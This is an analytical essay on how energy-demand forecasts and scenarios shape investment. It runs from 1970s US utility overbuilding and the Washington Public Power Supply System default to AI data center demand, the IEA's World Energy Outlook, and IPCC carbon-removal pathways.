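A large power station takes years to plan and build, so an electric utility has to start before the demand appears. Its demand forecast therefore leads to spending far more directly than Shell's scenarios did. In the United States, customers usually paid for that spending. *System Dynamics and the Electric Power Industry* (Ford, 1997) traces the arrangement to Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity monopoly in the early twentieth century. State commissions would set prices that let a utility recover its costs and earn a reasonable profit, and in return the utility would build enough to meet its customers' future needs.

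### The forecasts of the 1970s

From the 1940s to the 1960s, American demand for electricity grew by about 7 percent a year, enough to double every decade. Each generation of power stations was larger and more efficient than the last, so prices hardly rose. In *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that most utilities in the early 1970s forecast demand by extending this trend, without considering economic growth or the price of electricity. Growth then fell from 7.1 percent a year between 1960 and 1972 to 2.6 percent between 1973 and 1982.

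In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, the government body that promoted nuclear power, forecast rapid growth in electricity use. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) say in *What Can History Teach Us?* that the commission designed the forecast to sell nuclear plants, and that the resulting optimism led utilities to subsidise the early orders.

Forecasters were slow to accept that growth in electricity demand had slowed. From 1974 the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, published a ten-year forecast every year. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) found that these forecasts had been too high and that NERC had lowered its forecast growth rate each year. Plotted together, the forecasts spread out like the ribs of a fan. NREL's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (1994) reports that utilities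 expected growth of 5.7 percent a year in 1977, 4.0 percent in 1980, 2.8 percent in 1983 and 2.2 percent in 1985. Actual growth in the 1980s was about half the 6 percent that some forecasters had expected in the late 1970s.

Long construction times made these errors more expensive. Ford gives the example of a utility that needs 10 gigawatts of capacity today and expects that need to grow 7 percent a year. If it can build a plant in five years, it must plan for 14 gigawatts. By the 1970s, coal and nuclear plants were taking ten years or more to build, and ten years of the same growth requires 20 gigawatts. The utility had to commit to plants based on a more distant forecast and borrow much more relative to its size.

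Utilities cancelled over 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983 and still had too many plants. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, generating capacity grew by almost half from 1973 to 1982. The reserve margin, the capacity a utility has beyond peak demand, rose from about 21 to 33 percent. In earlier decades, demand growth would soon have absorbed the surplus. An excess of 15 percent disappears in about two years if demand grows at 7 percent a year, but takes seven years at 2 percent.

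### How overbuilding reduced demand

A regulated utility's price depends on its costs divided by its sales. If sales are 20 percent below forecast, the fixed cost of the plants per kilowatt-hour is 25 percent higher than planned. The higher price leads customers to use less electricity, so the fixed cost is spread over fewer kilowatt-hours and the price rises again. A forecast of high demand is self-defeating in this case, because the cost of the plants built to meet it pushes demand down. Costello and Hemphill (2014) recall that in the 1980s people spoke of a "death spiral", in which rising prices would leave utilities in lasting financial trouble.

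The process settles down if customers don't react too strongly. If a 10 percent price rise reduces sales by 5 percent, the utility collects about 4.5 percent more money and can cover its costs. If sales fall by 15 percent, it collects less than before, and raising the price again reduces revenue further. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that a 10 percent rise would reduce demand by 1 or 2 percent at first and by 5 to 10 percent in the long run. On those estimates, the industry as a whole was probably safe from an endless spiral, though if demand fell by the full 10 percent, a price rise would eventually bring in almost no extra revenue.

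### The Washington default

The best-documented case is the Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of public utilities in Washington State. By 1974 it had set out to build five nuclear plants. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for plants 4 and 5. The SEC (1988), the federal securities regulator, described this as the largest default on publicly issued securities in American history.

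The region's demand forecast was partly circular. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sold power from the Columbia River dams to about 100 small public utilities. Many had no forecasting staff, so Bonneville prepared their forecasts or helped to. A regional committee added these to the larger utilities' forecasts, and Bonneville then cited the total as evidence of a coming shortage. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a planning body created by Congress in 1980, points out this circularity in its history of the affair. But the small utilities accounted for only about a fifth of the forecast demand, according to *Bonneville Power Administration and Rural Electrification Administration Actions and Activities* (1982), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The larger utilities, which accounted for 60 percent, made their own forecasts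 and were just as optimistic. Bonneville defended the total in public, but GAO found no sign that it had independently checked the methods used to produce it.

In June 1976 Bonneville sent its customers a "notice of insufficiency", warning that it could not meet their growing needs after 1983. The next month, 88 public utilities signed "take-or-pay" contracts for plants 4 and 5, agreeing to pay even if the plants were never finished. GAO could not measure the notice's influence, but a number of the utilities said it was a strong factor. Some also had other motives, such as wanting their own plants and less dependence on Bonneville.

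To settle a lawsuit by environmentalists, Seattle commissioned its own demand study, *Energy 1990*. It concluded that conservation could meet much of the city's future need and that people would use less electricity as prices rose, contrary to what the regional forecasters had assumed. In July 1976, the month the 88 utilities signed, the city council refused to join them. This is good evidence that the forecast mattered, since a utility in the same region with a different forecast made the opposite decision. It isn't conclusive, because a city with strong environmental groups might have refused anyway.

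The expected cost of plants 4 and 5 rose from $2.4 billion in 1976 to $7.8 billion by 1981. The expected cost of all five plants reached $24 billion. In *Default for Washington Power?*, published in April 1983, a few months before the default, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco traced the Supply System's financial problems to these overruns, which had raised electricity prices and so slowed the growth of demand. Utilities had expected consumption to grow by 7 percent a year in the 1970s, but it grew by 4 percent.

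The dates support only part of this explanation. Bonneville's average wholesale price quadrupled from 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1979 to 1.2 cents in 1983, mostly because it was responsible for the costs of plants 1, 2 and 3. That was too late to explain much of a shortfall that had built up during the 1970s. The price rises probably did more to reduce demand in the early 1980s, when forecasters lowered expected growth to 2 percent. By then the Supply System was also borrowing to pay interest. When it sold its last bonds for plants 4 and 5, in March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar it borrowed went to interest.

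The Supply System cancelled plants 4 and 5 in January 1982. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal authority to sign the contracts for them, and the Supply System defaulted on the bonds in August. According to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*, bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar. The courts upheld the contracts for plants 1, 2 and 3, so electricity customers paid for those plants. Only plant 2 ever operated. In 2020 Bonneville was still paying about $87 million a year for plants 1 and 3.

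### Other causes of the slowdown

Nationally, higher prices could account for much of the slowdown in demand. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that electricity prices rose by about 4 percent a year more than inflation between 1970 and 1982. By its estimates of how customers respond in the long run, that would cut annual demand growth by 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with an actual fall of 4.5 points. But customers take years to replace their heating systems and machinery, so the full effect would have come later. Surplus plants also caused only part of the price rise. Fuel became more expensive after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, and high inflation and interest rates raised the cost of every plant, including the plants that were needed.

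Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, doubts that prices explain the slowdown at all. His first argument is that electricity in the early 1990s cost little more in real terms than in 1970, and less than in 1960. That argument is weakened by the rise and later fall in prices between 1970 and the early 1990s, which the comparison leaves out. His better argument is that oil, gas and coal prices rose much more than electricity prices, which should have led factories to use more electricity, yet industrial demand slowed too. Hudson gives more weight to better information for consumers, efficiency standards for appliances, and separate meters for apartments whose tenants had shared one.

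Craig and colleagues also emphasise efficiency. They found that total American energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the range that forecasters in the 1970s had thought plausible. The last official forecast before the 1973 embargo was nearly twice the actual figure. A 1979 forecast co-written by the economist Dale Jorgenson was more than 60 percent too high, even though it assumed roughly the right oil and electricity prices for 2000. Something other than price evidently caused the error, and Craig and colleagues think the model failed to account for the economy's ability to become more efficient after the oil shocks.

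Another retrospective, *NERC summary load forecasts*, attributes the errors in NERC's forecasts from 1974 to 1983 to a slower economy as well as to prices. Most likely, the oil shocks and weaker economic growth caused the original shortfall in demand, and the cost of unneeded plants later deepened it, though nobody has reliably measured by how much.

A forecast of low demand could also help lower demand. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission saw that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, and correctly predicted that growth in electricity use would slow. Craig and colleagues report that the state, and later the federal government, turned the results of this kind of analysis into law. This lowered demand further, and utilities cancelled many of the plants they had ordered.

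After regulators refused to let some utilities charge customers for unneeded plants, Hudson writes, a slightly low forecast became the safer choice. Demand then grew by 3 percent a year from 1986 to 1991, while NERC was forecasting about 2 percent. But Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues found that most forecasts made by twelve western utilities in the mid-2000s were too high again, largely because the utilities had expected too much economic growth.

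### The 1999 claim about the internet

In May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins about the electricity used by the Internet* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article, which claims that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. According to RMI, the energy institute that hosts the exchange, the underlying paper claimed that the internet used 8 percent of American electricity in 1998 and would use 50 percent in 2008. Huber and Mills had prepared that paper for the Greening Earth Society, a group funded by a coal-industry association.

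Jonathan Koomey, a scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and four colleagues checked the figures, replacing Mills's assumptions with measured data where they could. *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999) concluded that Mills had overestimated the internet's electricity use by about a factor of eight, which would make it roughly 1 percent of the national total. A fuller assessment, described on the laboratory's page *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, found that all office equipment in the country, including network equipment, used about 2 percent. Mills defended his estimate before Congress, and the laboratory published a reply to his testimony saying that the data did not show the explosive growth he described.

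The claim spread anyway. *The Computer and the Dynamo*, published in American Scientist, looked for the origin of the 8 percent figure and traced every appearance it followed back to Huber and Mills. Readers who saw the number in several places might have thought that several people had measured it.

Connecting the claim to any power plant is much harder. American companies built many gas-fired plants in the years around 2000, and some built too many, so the timing is consistent with an effect. But Ford had described the main reasons for such a boom two years before the *Forbes* article: gas was cheap, new gas plants were efficient and fairly small, and deregulation was allowing private companies to build them without a monopoly. The article also called for coal, while the boom was in gas. The article may have encouraged some investors, but showing that would take a loan application or a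 board paper that relied on it.

### AI data centers

Data centers have since become large users of electricity. In its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023 and forecast that they would use 6.7 to 12 percent in 2028. Enlit World reported in April 2026 that data centers worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected in November 2026 that this would double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). The agency's cases for 2035 in *Energy and AI* (2025) diverge widely, from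 about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours.

Forecasts for a single utility are less certain still, because they depend on requests from developers. Suppose a company wants one 500-megawatt data center and applies to three utilities because it doesn't know which can connect it soonest. If each utility adds the project to its forecast, the region appears to need 1,500 megawatts. Other applicants are speculators who have no customer and hope to sell a site with a place in the queue. Both practices make sense for developers because applying has often been cheap compared with the value of an early connection. A forecast of scarce power encourages developers to apply earlier and in more places, which raises the next forecast.

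Utilities can discount the requests, but they have little history from which to judge by how much. A regulated utility that earns a profit on what it builds also has some reason not to discount them heavily. Caution is another reason. Brattle's *Electricity Demand Growth and Forecasting in a Time of Change* (2024) warns that although forecasting too much demand has been the problem historically, forecasting too little has become more harmful because new plants and transmission lines take so long to connect.

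Brattle, a consultancy, adds that where the pace of new supply limits demand in the short term, planners forecasting demand are in effect forecasting supply. This applies to many data centers. The International Energy Agency found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and expects that developers won't build all of them. If a utility in such a place builds more capacity, it can attract data centers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and the forecast comes true partly because the utility acted on it. A utility with an idle plant also has good reason to recruit customers. There is a precedent on the Columbia River, where Ford says aluminium smelters came to use cheap power from the federal dams.

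An electricity forecast can be self-fulfilling for one utility while having much less effect on total demand. A data center that moves from Virginia to Ohio makes Ohio's forecast more accurate and Virginia's less so. Total demand rises only if the extra capacity lets companies build data centers they would not otherwise have built anywhere. That is plausible while power is scarce, but the number of new data centers in one state isn't enough to establish that it is happening.

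If the expected demand never arrives, who bears the loss depends on who owns the power plants. Shareholders and lenders bear much of it when the owners are independent companies. If a regulated utility owns the plants, its other customers may pay through higher bills unless regulators refuse to allow the cost, and they usually also pay for new transmission lines. Household bills can therefore rise even if the local data centers that do arrive pay their full share.

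Regulators have begun to make developers carry more of the risk. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved special terms for large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio. Developers must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years, including a period of gradual start-up. They must also show that they can afford the project and pay a fee if they cancel. AEP Ohio had received requests for about 30 gigawatts, which fell to about 13 gigawatts after the terms took effect. The drop suggests that a forecast based on the original requests would have been far too high, though it isn't an exact measure of speculation, because some of the developers who left may have had real projects that the terms made too expensive.

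Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, deals with duplicate requests more directly. Developers of large new loads, generally 75 megawatts or more, must tell the utility whether they have a similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead them to withdraw this one. They must also pay at least $100,000 for the initial study of their connection. The disclosure rule does not cover requests in other states, such as Oklahoma.

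Minimum payments resemble the take-or-pay contracts of 1976, which failed because the utilities had no authority to sign them. A data center company's contract is less likely to fail for that reason, but it is worth little if the company goes bankrupt, so regulators also ask for deposits or other security. Even a solvent company may be committed for only 12 years, while a gas plant can run for 30 years or more. If the data center closes when the commitment ends, the utility has to find another buyer for the power or recover the plant's remaining cost from its other customers.

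## The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook

Western oil importers founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the Arab embargo, to coordinate their emergency stocks. Its best-known publication, the World Energy Outlook, has appeared every year since 1998 and describes how the world's energy supply and demand might develop over several decades. Governments and companies around the world rely on the agency's analysis and data for their energy policies, according to the Oman Observer's *Oil & Gas demand to grow until 2050, peak around 2030*. Oil companies test planned projects against its scenarios, and banks use them to judge whether their lending fits a climate target. The agency's influence is harder to trace than that of a 1970s utility that built a power plant based on its own forecast, because the agency builds nothing and most of its readers also use other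 sources.

### How the agency builds its scenarios

The Outlook's three main scenarios start from the same data and share the same assumptions about population and economic growth. They differ mostly in policy, as the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) explains. Current Policies is a baseline that includes only the laws and measures already in place. Stated Policies adds measures that governments have proposed or set out in strategy documents, to the extent that the agency thinks governments can carry them out. Net Zero Emissions by 2050 is a normative pathway for limiting warming to 1.5°C.

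Japan's fuel standards show the difference between the first two scenarios. The standards require new cars to use about 4 litres per 100 kilometres by 2030, and cars meet that target in both scenarios. Under Current Policies, fuel use then stays at that level. Under Stated Policies, the agency assumes that Japan will keep tightening its rules, and fuel use falls to about 3 litres in 2050.

Current Policies also contains a judgement about technology. The agency assumes that weak grids, scarce finance and similar obstacles will often make people adopt new equipment more slowly than they have in recent years. It warns against calling the scenario "business as usual", because business as usual in a fast-growing industry would mean continued growth.

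The resulting figures for oil and gas are far apart:

| Scenario and edition | Oil, million barrels a day | Gas, billion cubic metres a year |
|---|---|---|
| Current Policies, 2025 | 113 in 2050, after continuous growth | 5,600 in 2050, after continuous growth |
| Stated Policies, 2025 | levels off at 102 around 2030, then slowly declines | grows into the 2030s |
| Stated Policies, 2026 | peaks around 2030; just over 101 in 2035 | grows until about 2035 |
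| Net Zero, original 2021 version | 24 in 2050 | 1,750 in 2050 |

The 2025 figures are in the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* and *Expanding the world we know*. For 2026, Gulf Times' *Mideast crisis 'largest threat' to energy security ever* (2026) gives the dates of the peaks, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* gives the figure for 2035. The gap in 2050 between the highest and lowest scenarios is almost as large as the roughly 100 million barrels of oil a day that the world used in 2024.

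These scenarios differ enough by 2030 to lead an investor to opposite conclusions. Plants due to open by then would be able to export 300 billion cubic metres of LNG a year, increasing the world's supply by half. In the 2025 edition's Current Policies scenario, buyers take all of it. In the Stated Policies scenario, 65 billion cubic metres go unsold in 2030, and prices are lower.

The agency says every year that none of its scenarios is a forecast, but journalists mostly ignore this. For example, Gulf Times wrote that the agency forecasts a peak in oil demand around 2030, and S&P Global called the Stated Policies Scenario in the 2024 edition the agency's "base case".

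### The solar projections

The Outlook's worst errors were about solar power. The Economist reported in 2024 that the agency had expected the world's solar capacity to grow from 23 gigawatts in 2009 to 244 gigawatts in 2030, a level it passed in 2016. The 2010 edition projected 180 gigawatts in 2024, but capacity reached that level around the beginning of 2015. By the end of 2024 the world had more than 2,000 gigawatts, after growth of about 35 percent a year since 2009. Developers now add about 540 gigawatts a year, more than twice the total capacity the agency once expected for 2030.

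Edition after edition projected that annual solar additions would stay nearly flat from the latest year, while actual additions kept rising. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, showed this in a widely copied chart. Part of the reason is the scenario's design. It includes only the policies governments have announced, so it will always fall short if they keep adding subsidies and targets, and the agency could fairly answer that it had never called the figures forecasts. But the agency also made a mistake about technology, because solar panels became cheaper faster than it had assumed. The 2025 edition's Current Policies Scenario is flat again, with annual solar additions staying at about 540 gigawatts until 2035.

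Carrington and Stephenson (2018), in *The politics of energy scenarios*, asked whether projections like these were holding back the transition to renewable energy. Such an effect is plausible because a minister who reads that solar will supply one or two percent of the world's electricity has little reason to plan for more, and a pension fund may see the whole industry as a niche. If enough people behave this way, the low projection is partly self-fulfilling.

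Nobody seems to have shown that the Outlook's low projections slowed the growth of solar power. Evidence would be something like a ministry's plan or a bank's credit paper in which a low figure from the Outlook led to a smaller solar programme. The industry's growth limits how strong the effect can have been, though it might have grown faster still with better projections. Investors could also consult Greenpeace's much higher projections, which turned out to be closer. A low projection can even speed up growth, if governments that want more solar power respond to it with larger subsidies.

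Any damage from the Outlook's low solar projections was probably greatest where planning takes longest, as it does for electricity grids. A grid company that sized its lines for those projections would have built too little. Annual investment in electricity generation has risen by almost 70 percent since 2015, while spending on grids has grown at less than half that pace, and operators increasingly have to turn wind and solar plants down because the lines can't carry their output. Slow permits and transformer shortages also explain the lag, and no study has separated their effect from that of the projections. Panel manufacturers evidently weren't discouraged, since in 2024 they had enough factories to make more than twice as many panels as developers installed.

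### The 2021 Net Zero report

In 2021 the British presidency of the COP26 climate summit asked the agency what the 1.5°C goal would mean for energy. The agency responded with *Net Zero by 2050*, published on 18 May 2021. The report's most quoted finding was that its pathway required no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved, and no new coal mines.

This finding follows from the agency's assumption about demand. Oil use in the pathway falls from about 90 million barrels a day in 2020 to 24 million in 2050, or about 4.3 percent a year. Output from existing fields falls by roughly 4 percent a year, even when their owners keep investing in them. Because the two declines nearly match, existing fields are enough to meet demand. If demand stays near 100 million barrels a day, they are not enough and the finding no longer holds. Many people who quoted the finding did not mention that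 it depends on falling demand.

Banks provide the clearest evidence that someone used the report. HSBC used the pathway as the benchmark for its target of cutting the emissions it finances in oil and gas by 34 percent by 2030. In December 2022 it also said it would stop directly financing new fields approved after the end of 2021, a rule that closely resembles the agency's finding. But the bank could still make general loans to oil companies, which can spend them on new fields. The documents therefore show that the report shaped a lending rule, but not that any oil stayed in the ground. The wider movement among banks did not last. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, through which large banks had coordinated their climate targets, closed in October 2025.

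Oil companies changed their plans much less. About a year and a half after the report, Mike Coffin of the think tank Carbon Tracker told E&E News that the largest companies had kept approving new projects and all planned to continue. The report can't have caused the boldest plan to shrink, BP's promise to cut its oil and gas output by 40 percent by 2030, because BP made it in August 2020, before the report came out. BP weakened the promise in 2023 and dropped it in 2025.

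The report also came too late to explain the most famous court ruling. On 26 May 2021, eight days after the report, a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 percent by 2030. The judges had heard the arguments the previous December, and they relied mainly on climate science and human rights standards. In the appeal, the environmental group Milieudefensie used the pathway, among other sources, to argue for a specific rate of cuts. In November 2024 the appeal court found that these sources did not establish a percentage binding on one company, and cancelled the order. It added that investment in new oil and gas fields might conflict with Shell's duty to limit climate change. Lawyers can therefore use a normative pathway as evidence of what a company ought to do, though in this case it was not enough to secure the order.

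Share prices could in principle provide a cleaner test, because traders react within hours. Griffin, Jaffe and colleagues (2015), in *Science and the stock market*, tried this with a 2009 *Nature* article, which found that staying below 2°C meant burning less than half of the world's proven fossil fuel reserves. Shares in the 63 largest American oil and gas companies fell by 1.5 to 2 percent over three days. No comparable result seems to exist for the agency's report. A researcher could only use the short period before the day of the Shell ruling, because later changes in oil share prices had several possible causes. On that same day, ExxonMobil's shareholders also elected directors whom a small climate-minded investor had put forward against the company's wishes.

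### Peak demand and the fear of shortages

OPEC and American officials accuse the agency of the opposite fault from the one Carrington and Stephenson saw. They argue that projecting a peak in oil demand discourages investment in drilling, which will lead to shortages for consumers. In September 2023 Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, wrote in the *Financial Times* that demand for oil, gas and coal would each peak before 2030 under existing policies. Two days later OPEC replied that acting on such narratives would lead to "energy chaos".

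A forecast of falling demand can reduce oil supply because oil projects last so long. A company that approves an offshore field now may wait five years for the first oil and sell most of it in the 2030s and 2040s. If it expects demand to be falling by then, it also expects lower prices and may not approve the field. Meanwhile, output from existing fields keeps declining. If demand then doesn't fall, supply runs short and prices rise. High prices would make people use less oil, so the projected peak might still come true, but much more painfully than through the switch to electric cars that the agency had in mind.

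However, existing fields decline so quickly that even a company that believes in the peak has plenty of reason to drill. If fields producing 100 million barrels a day today lost 4 percent a year, they would produce about 66 million in ten years. In the 2026 edition's Stated Policies scenario, demand is still just over 101 million barrels a day in 2035. Projects under construction will fill some of that gap, but new wells and fields have to fill the rest. A projected peak matters more for the few projects that need high prices for several decades, such as new oil sands mines.

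Investment data fit the accusation poorly. Spending on oil and gas production fell by 44 percent between 2014 and 2016 because the oil price had collapsed from over $100 a barrel to under $30. The agency was not projecting a peak at the time. Even in its 2019 edition, oil demand in the Stated Policies scenario was still growing slowly in the 2030s, and the 2023 edition was the first in which all three fossil fuels peaked before 2030 in that scenario. Spending fell by about another third in 2020 because of the pandemic, but was back at its 2019 level in 2023, as the agency's projected peak moved closer.

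Most oil executives gave another reason for holding back. When the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas asked them in March 2022 why listed producers were restraining growth despite high prices, 59 percent named investors' demands for financial discipline. Shareholders had lost a lot of money on shale oil and wanted dividends. Only about a tenth named environmental, social and governance concerns, the category that would include worries about the climate. The survey can't rule out that expectations of a peak also led shareholders to prefer cash to growth, but their losses are enough to explain that preference.

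The shortage also did not arrive as described. By 2025 the agency was reporting a large surplus of oil, companies were spending $540 billion a year on oil supply, and they had approved a surge of new LNG plants even though the Stated Policies scenario showed a glut. A war caused the 2026 shortage. The agency itself warned in 2018 that companies were approving only about half the conventional oil projects needed to avoid a squeeze by 2025, but in 2024, S&P Global notes, it said that the risk of underinvestment had "receded".

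### The return of Current Policies

People who wanted less investment in fossil fuels tried to change the Outlook before the Trump administration did. In April 2019 a group of investors and scientists asked Birol to make a 1.5°C scenario central to the Outlook, because they thought its main scenario was steering money into oil and gas. The agency dropped the Current Policies scenario in 2020 and did not bring it back until 2025. It later said it had dropped the scenario because the pandemic had disrupted energy markets and policy. From 2021 to 2024 the Outlook's main scenarios were Stated Policies, Net Zero and one in which governments met all their announced climate pledges on time.

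In March 2024 pressure came from the other side, when two leading Republicans in Congress wrote to Birol that the agency was discouraging investment in oil, gas and coal. Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, called the agency's projections of peak demand "nonsensical", and in July 2025 he said that the United States, its largest funder, would either reform it or leave. That November the agency brought back the Current Policies scenario and made it the first one the Outlook discussed in detail, as Carbon Brief pointed out in its coverage of the 2025 edition.

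Birol told Bloomberg, in an interview republished by BusinessDay, that the main reason was growing uncertainty in politics, the economy and energy, and he rejected the suggestion of American pressure. The agency's written explanation was that the world had passed through the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed. That is a fair reason for having the scenario, but it doesn't explain why the agency waited until 2025. Governments had become less likely to carry out their stated plans, most obviously in Washington, so a baseline without those plans was more useful than before. American pressure probably also affected the decision, though the only public evidence for that is the timing. If the administration wanted the peak in oil demand removed from the Outlook entirely, it didn't succeed, because demand still levelled off around 2030 under Stated Policies.

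OPEC welcomed the edition as a "rendezvous with reality", in a statement quoted by Vietnam Star. The National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA), an American think tank directed by Mark Mills, who made the 1999 claim about coal and the internet, also welcomed it. NCEA's *the return of realism in global oil forecasts* argued that earlier editions had left out the path the world was on. But the Current Policies scenario isn't quite that path, because in it solar additions stop growing and electric car sales stall in most regions without strong policy support. Carbon Brief's Simon Evans has objected that the scenario in effect assumes every government will abandon its plans.

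Some readers took the same figures as a warning. OE Digital's *IEA's Bullish Oil Scenario a Wake-Up Call for Climate Action* highlighted the climate effects of using 113 million barrels a day. A high-demand baseline may encourage an oil company to drill and a government to pass laws that would make the drilling unprofitable, so its net effect could be to raise or lower oil use.

The 2025 Outlook also changed which scenario is in the middle of the range, though this was less noticed. In 2024 Stated Policies had the highest oil demand of the three main scenarios, and the middle one assumed that governments kept their pledges. In 2025 the agency left out the pledges scenario, because many countries were late in submitting new targets, and added Current Policies at the top. Stated Policies therefore became the middle scenario, and Gulf Times calls it that. Shell's managers were tempted to treat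 the middle of three scenarios as a best guess, and anyone who reads the Outlook that way now has a best guess with much higher oil demand.

The quarrel shows that governments believe scenarios influence investment, or at least that changing one is worth threatening to leave an international agency. It is poor evidence that scenarios do influence investment, because American officials had domestic reasons to attack a body associated with climate policy, whatever its effect on drilling. OPEC's complaint is odd on its face, since its members would sell their oil for more if their rivals stopped drilling. They have more to fear from customers who expect oil demand to peak and plan for electric cars instead of refineries. BNN Bloomberg's *OPEC sticks to robust oil demand outlook, sees no peak to 2050* (2026) reports that in its own outlook, OPEC still saw no sign of a peak before 2050 as of June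 2026.

The Trump administration could change the agency's figures more directly by changing American policy. Largely because of its policy changes, US renewable capacity in 2035 was 30 percent lower in the 2025 edition's Stated Policies Scenario than in the previous edition's. World oil demand in 2035 was 1.3 million barrels a day higher.

### The Hormuz crisis and the 2026 edition

In its 2024 edition, the IEA warned of a high potential for disruption to Middle Eastern oil and gas. About a fifth of the world's supply of both oil and LNG was shipped through the Strait of Hormuz. Such a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it in time to stop it from coming true. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and the strait closed to normal tanker traffic. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Lessons on Energy Security after the Hormuz Crisis* puts the interrupted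 flow at 18.4 million barrels a day and the shortfall after immediate offsets at about 11 million.

The 2026 Outlook came out on 19 November. *IEA* (Evans, 2026), Carbon Brief's analysis of it, found that the main scenarios had changed little despite the largest energy shock in history. This is partly because the Stated Policies scenario reflects what governments have formally decided or proposed, and they had had only nine months since the shock to write new energy laws.

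The agency modelled the shock in additional cases. In its Additional Response Case, governments respond by speeding up electrification and efficiency and relying less on imported fuel. Oil demand falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035, 4.4 million below Stated Policies, and to 85 million in 2050. Gas demand is more than 300 billion cubic metres lower than under Stated Policies, about as much as all the new LNG capacity due by 2030. If serious risks to shipping persist, the amount of oil the world needs through the Strait of Hormuz drops from 20 million barrels a day before the crisis to under 2 million by 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026).

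The response case depends on its readers more than any other part of the Outlook does, because it describes what governments might do and governments are its main audience. A minister who learns that other importers may electrify faster could decide to join them, expecting cheaper equipment or fearing that the country's car industry will become outdated. So far the agency has recorded responses more than it has caused them. Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026) reports the agency's count of 25 countries that had announced new electrification policies since February. Those announcements came before the Outlook, and the war is enough to explain them.

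Gulf exporters are responding too, with plans for pipelines that would carry about 7 million barrels a day around the strait. If the pipelines are built, Gulf oil will be safer to buy and importers will have less reason to give it up, which would work against the response case. The crisis may also ease before many of the new policies take effect. Six days before the Outlook appeared, the agency said in its monthly oil report that world supply had overtaken demand for the first time since the war began, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026).

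Birol repeated in November that none of the scenarios was a forecast. He also said that he saw no credible way for the energy world to go back to what it had been, which is a forecast. Many more people are likely to hear the head of the agency than to read how its scenarios are defined.

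## IPCC pathways and the promise of carbon removal

The IEA's Net Zero pathway ends in 2050 and is mostly about energy. Climate researchers write pathways that run to 2100 and also cover farms and forests. Governments usually see these in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for them. Most pathways that keep warming below 2°C depend on removing carbon on an enormous scale, usually by burning crops or wood for energy and burying the carbon, a method called *bioenergy with carbon capture and storage*, or BECCS.

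Almost nobody was using bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) when it entered the IPCC pathways. Critics argue that governments came to count on it anyway and so felt less need to cut emissions straight away.

### Who makes the pathways

The IPCC wrote its own emissions scenarios until 2006, when it handed the work to outside research teams (*Scenarios*, in a 2022 book edited by De Pryck and Hulme). According to *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018), the panel wanted to assess scenarios without also writing them. The separation was never complete. Some of the researchers behind the panel's earlier scenarios helped found the consortium that took over the work, and most leaders of modelling groups have also been IPCC authors.

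Research teams produce the pathways with *integrated assessment models*, computer models that link the economy, energy, land and climate. A team enters its assumptions about population, economic growth, the cost of each technology and how quickly each can spread. It then sets a climate goal, and the model typically calculates the cheapest way to reach it, decade by decade. The IPCC collects the published results, groups them by the warming they lead to, and reports what the pathways in each group have in common.

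The pathways that meet a temperature goal are therefore normative. Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues (2026) stress in *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* that these pathways are not predictions.

### Why the cheapest pathway removes carbon late

Warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted in total, so modellers can turn a temperature limit into a *carbon budget*, the amount the world can still emit. *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018), the summary of an IPCC special report, estimated the remaining budget at 580 billion tonnes for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 ºC. The world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year, which would use up the budget in about 14 years. Each tonne that people remove from the air later lets them emit another tonne now without exceeding the budget.

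A scenario can offset earlier emissions with later removal only if it may exceed the carbon budget for a while. Modellers have often applied the budget to the century as a whole, so a scenario can exceed it for decades and remove the excess by 2100. In between, the temperature may rise above the limit, which modellers call *overshoot*. If they require the limit to hold in every year, the scenario can still use removal to cancel out emissions from aircraft or farms, but it can't rely on later removal to make up for exceeding the budget earlier.

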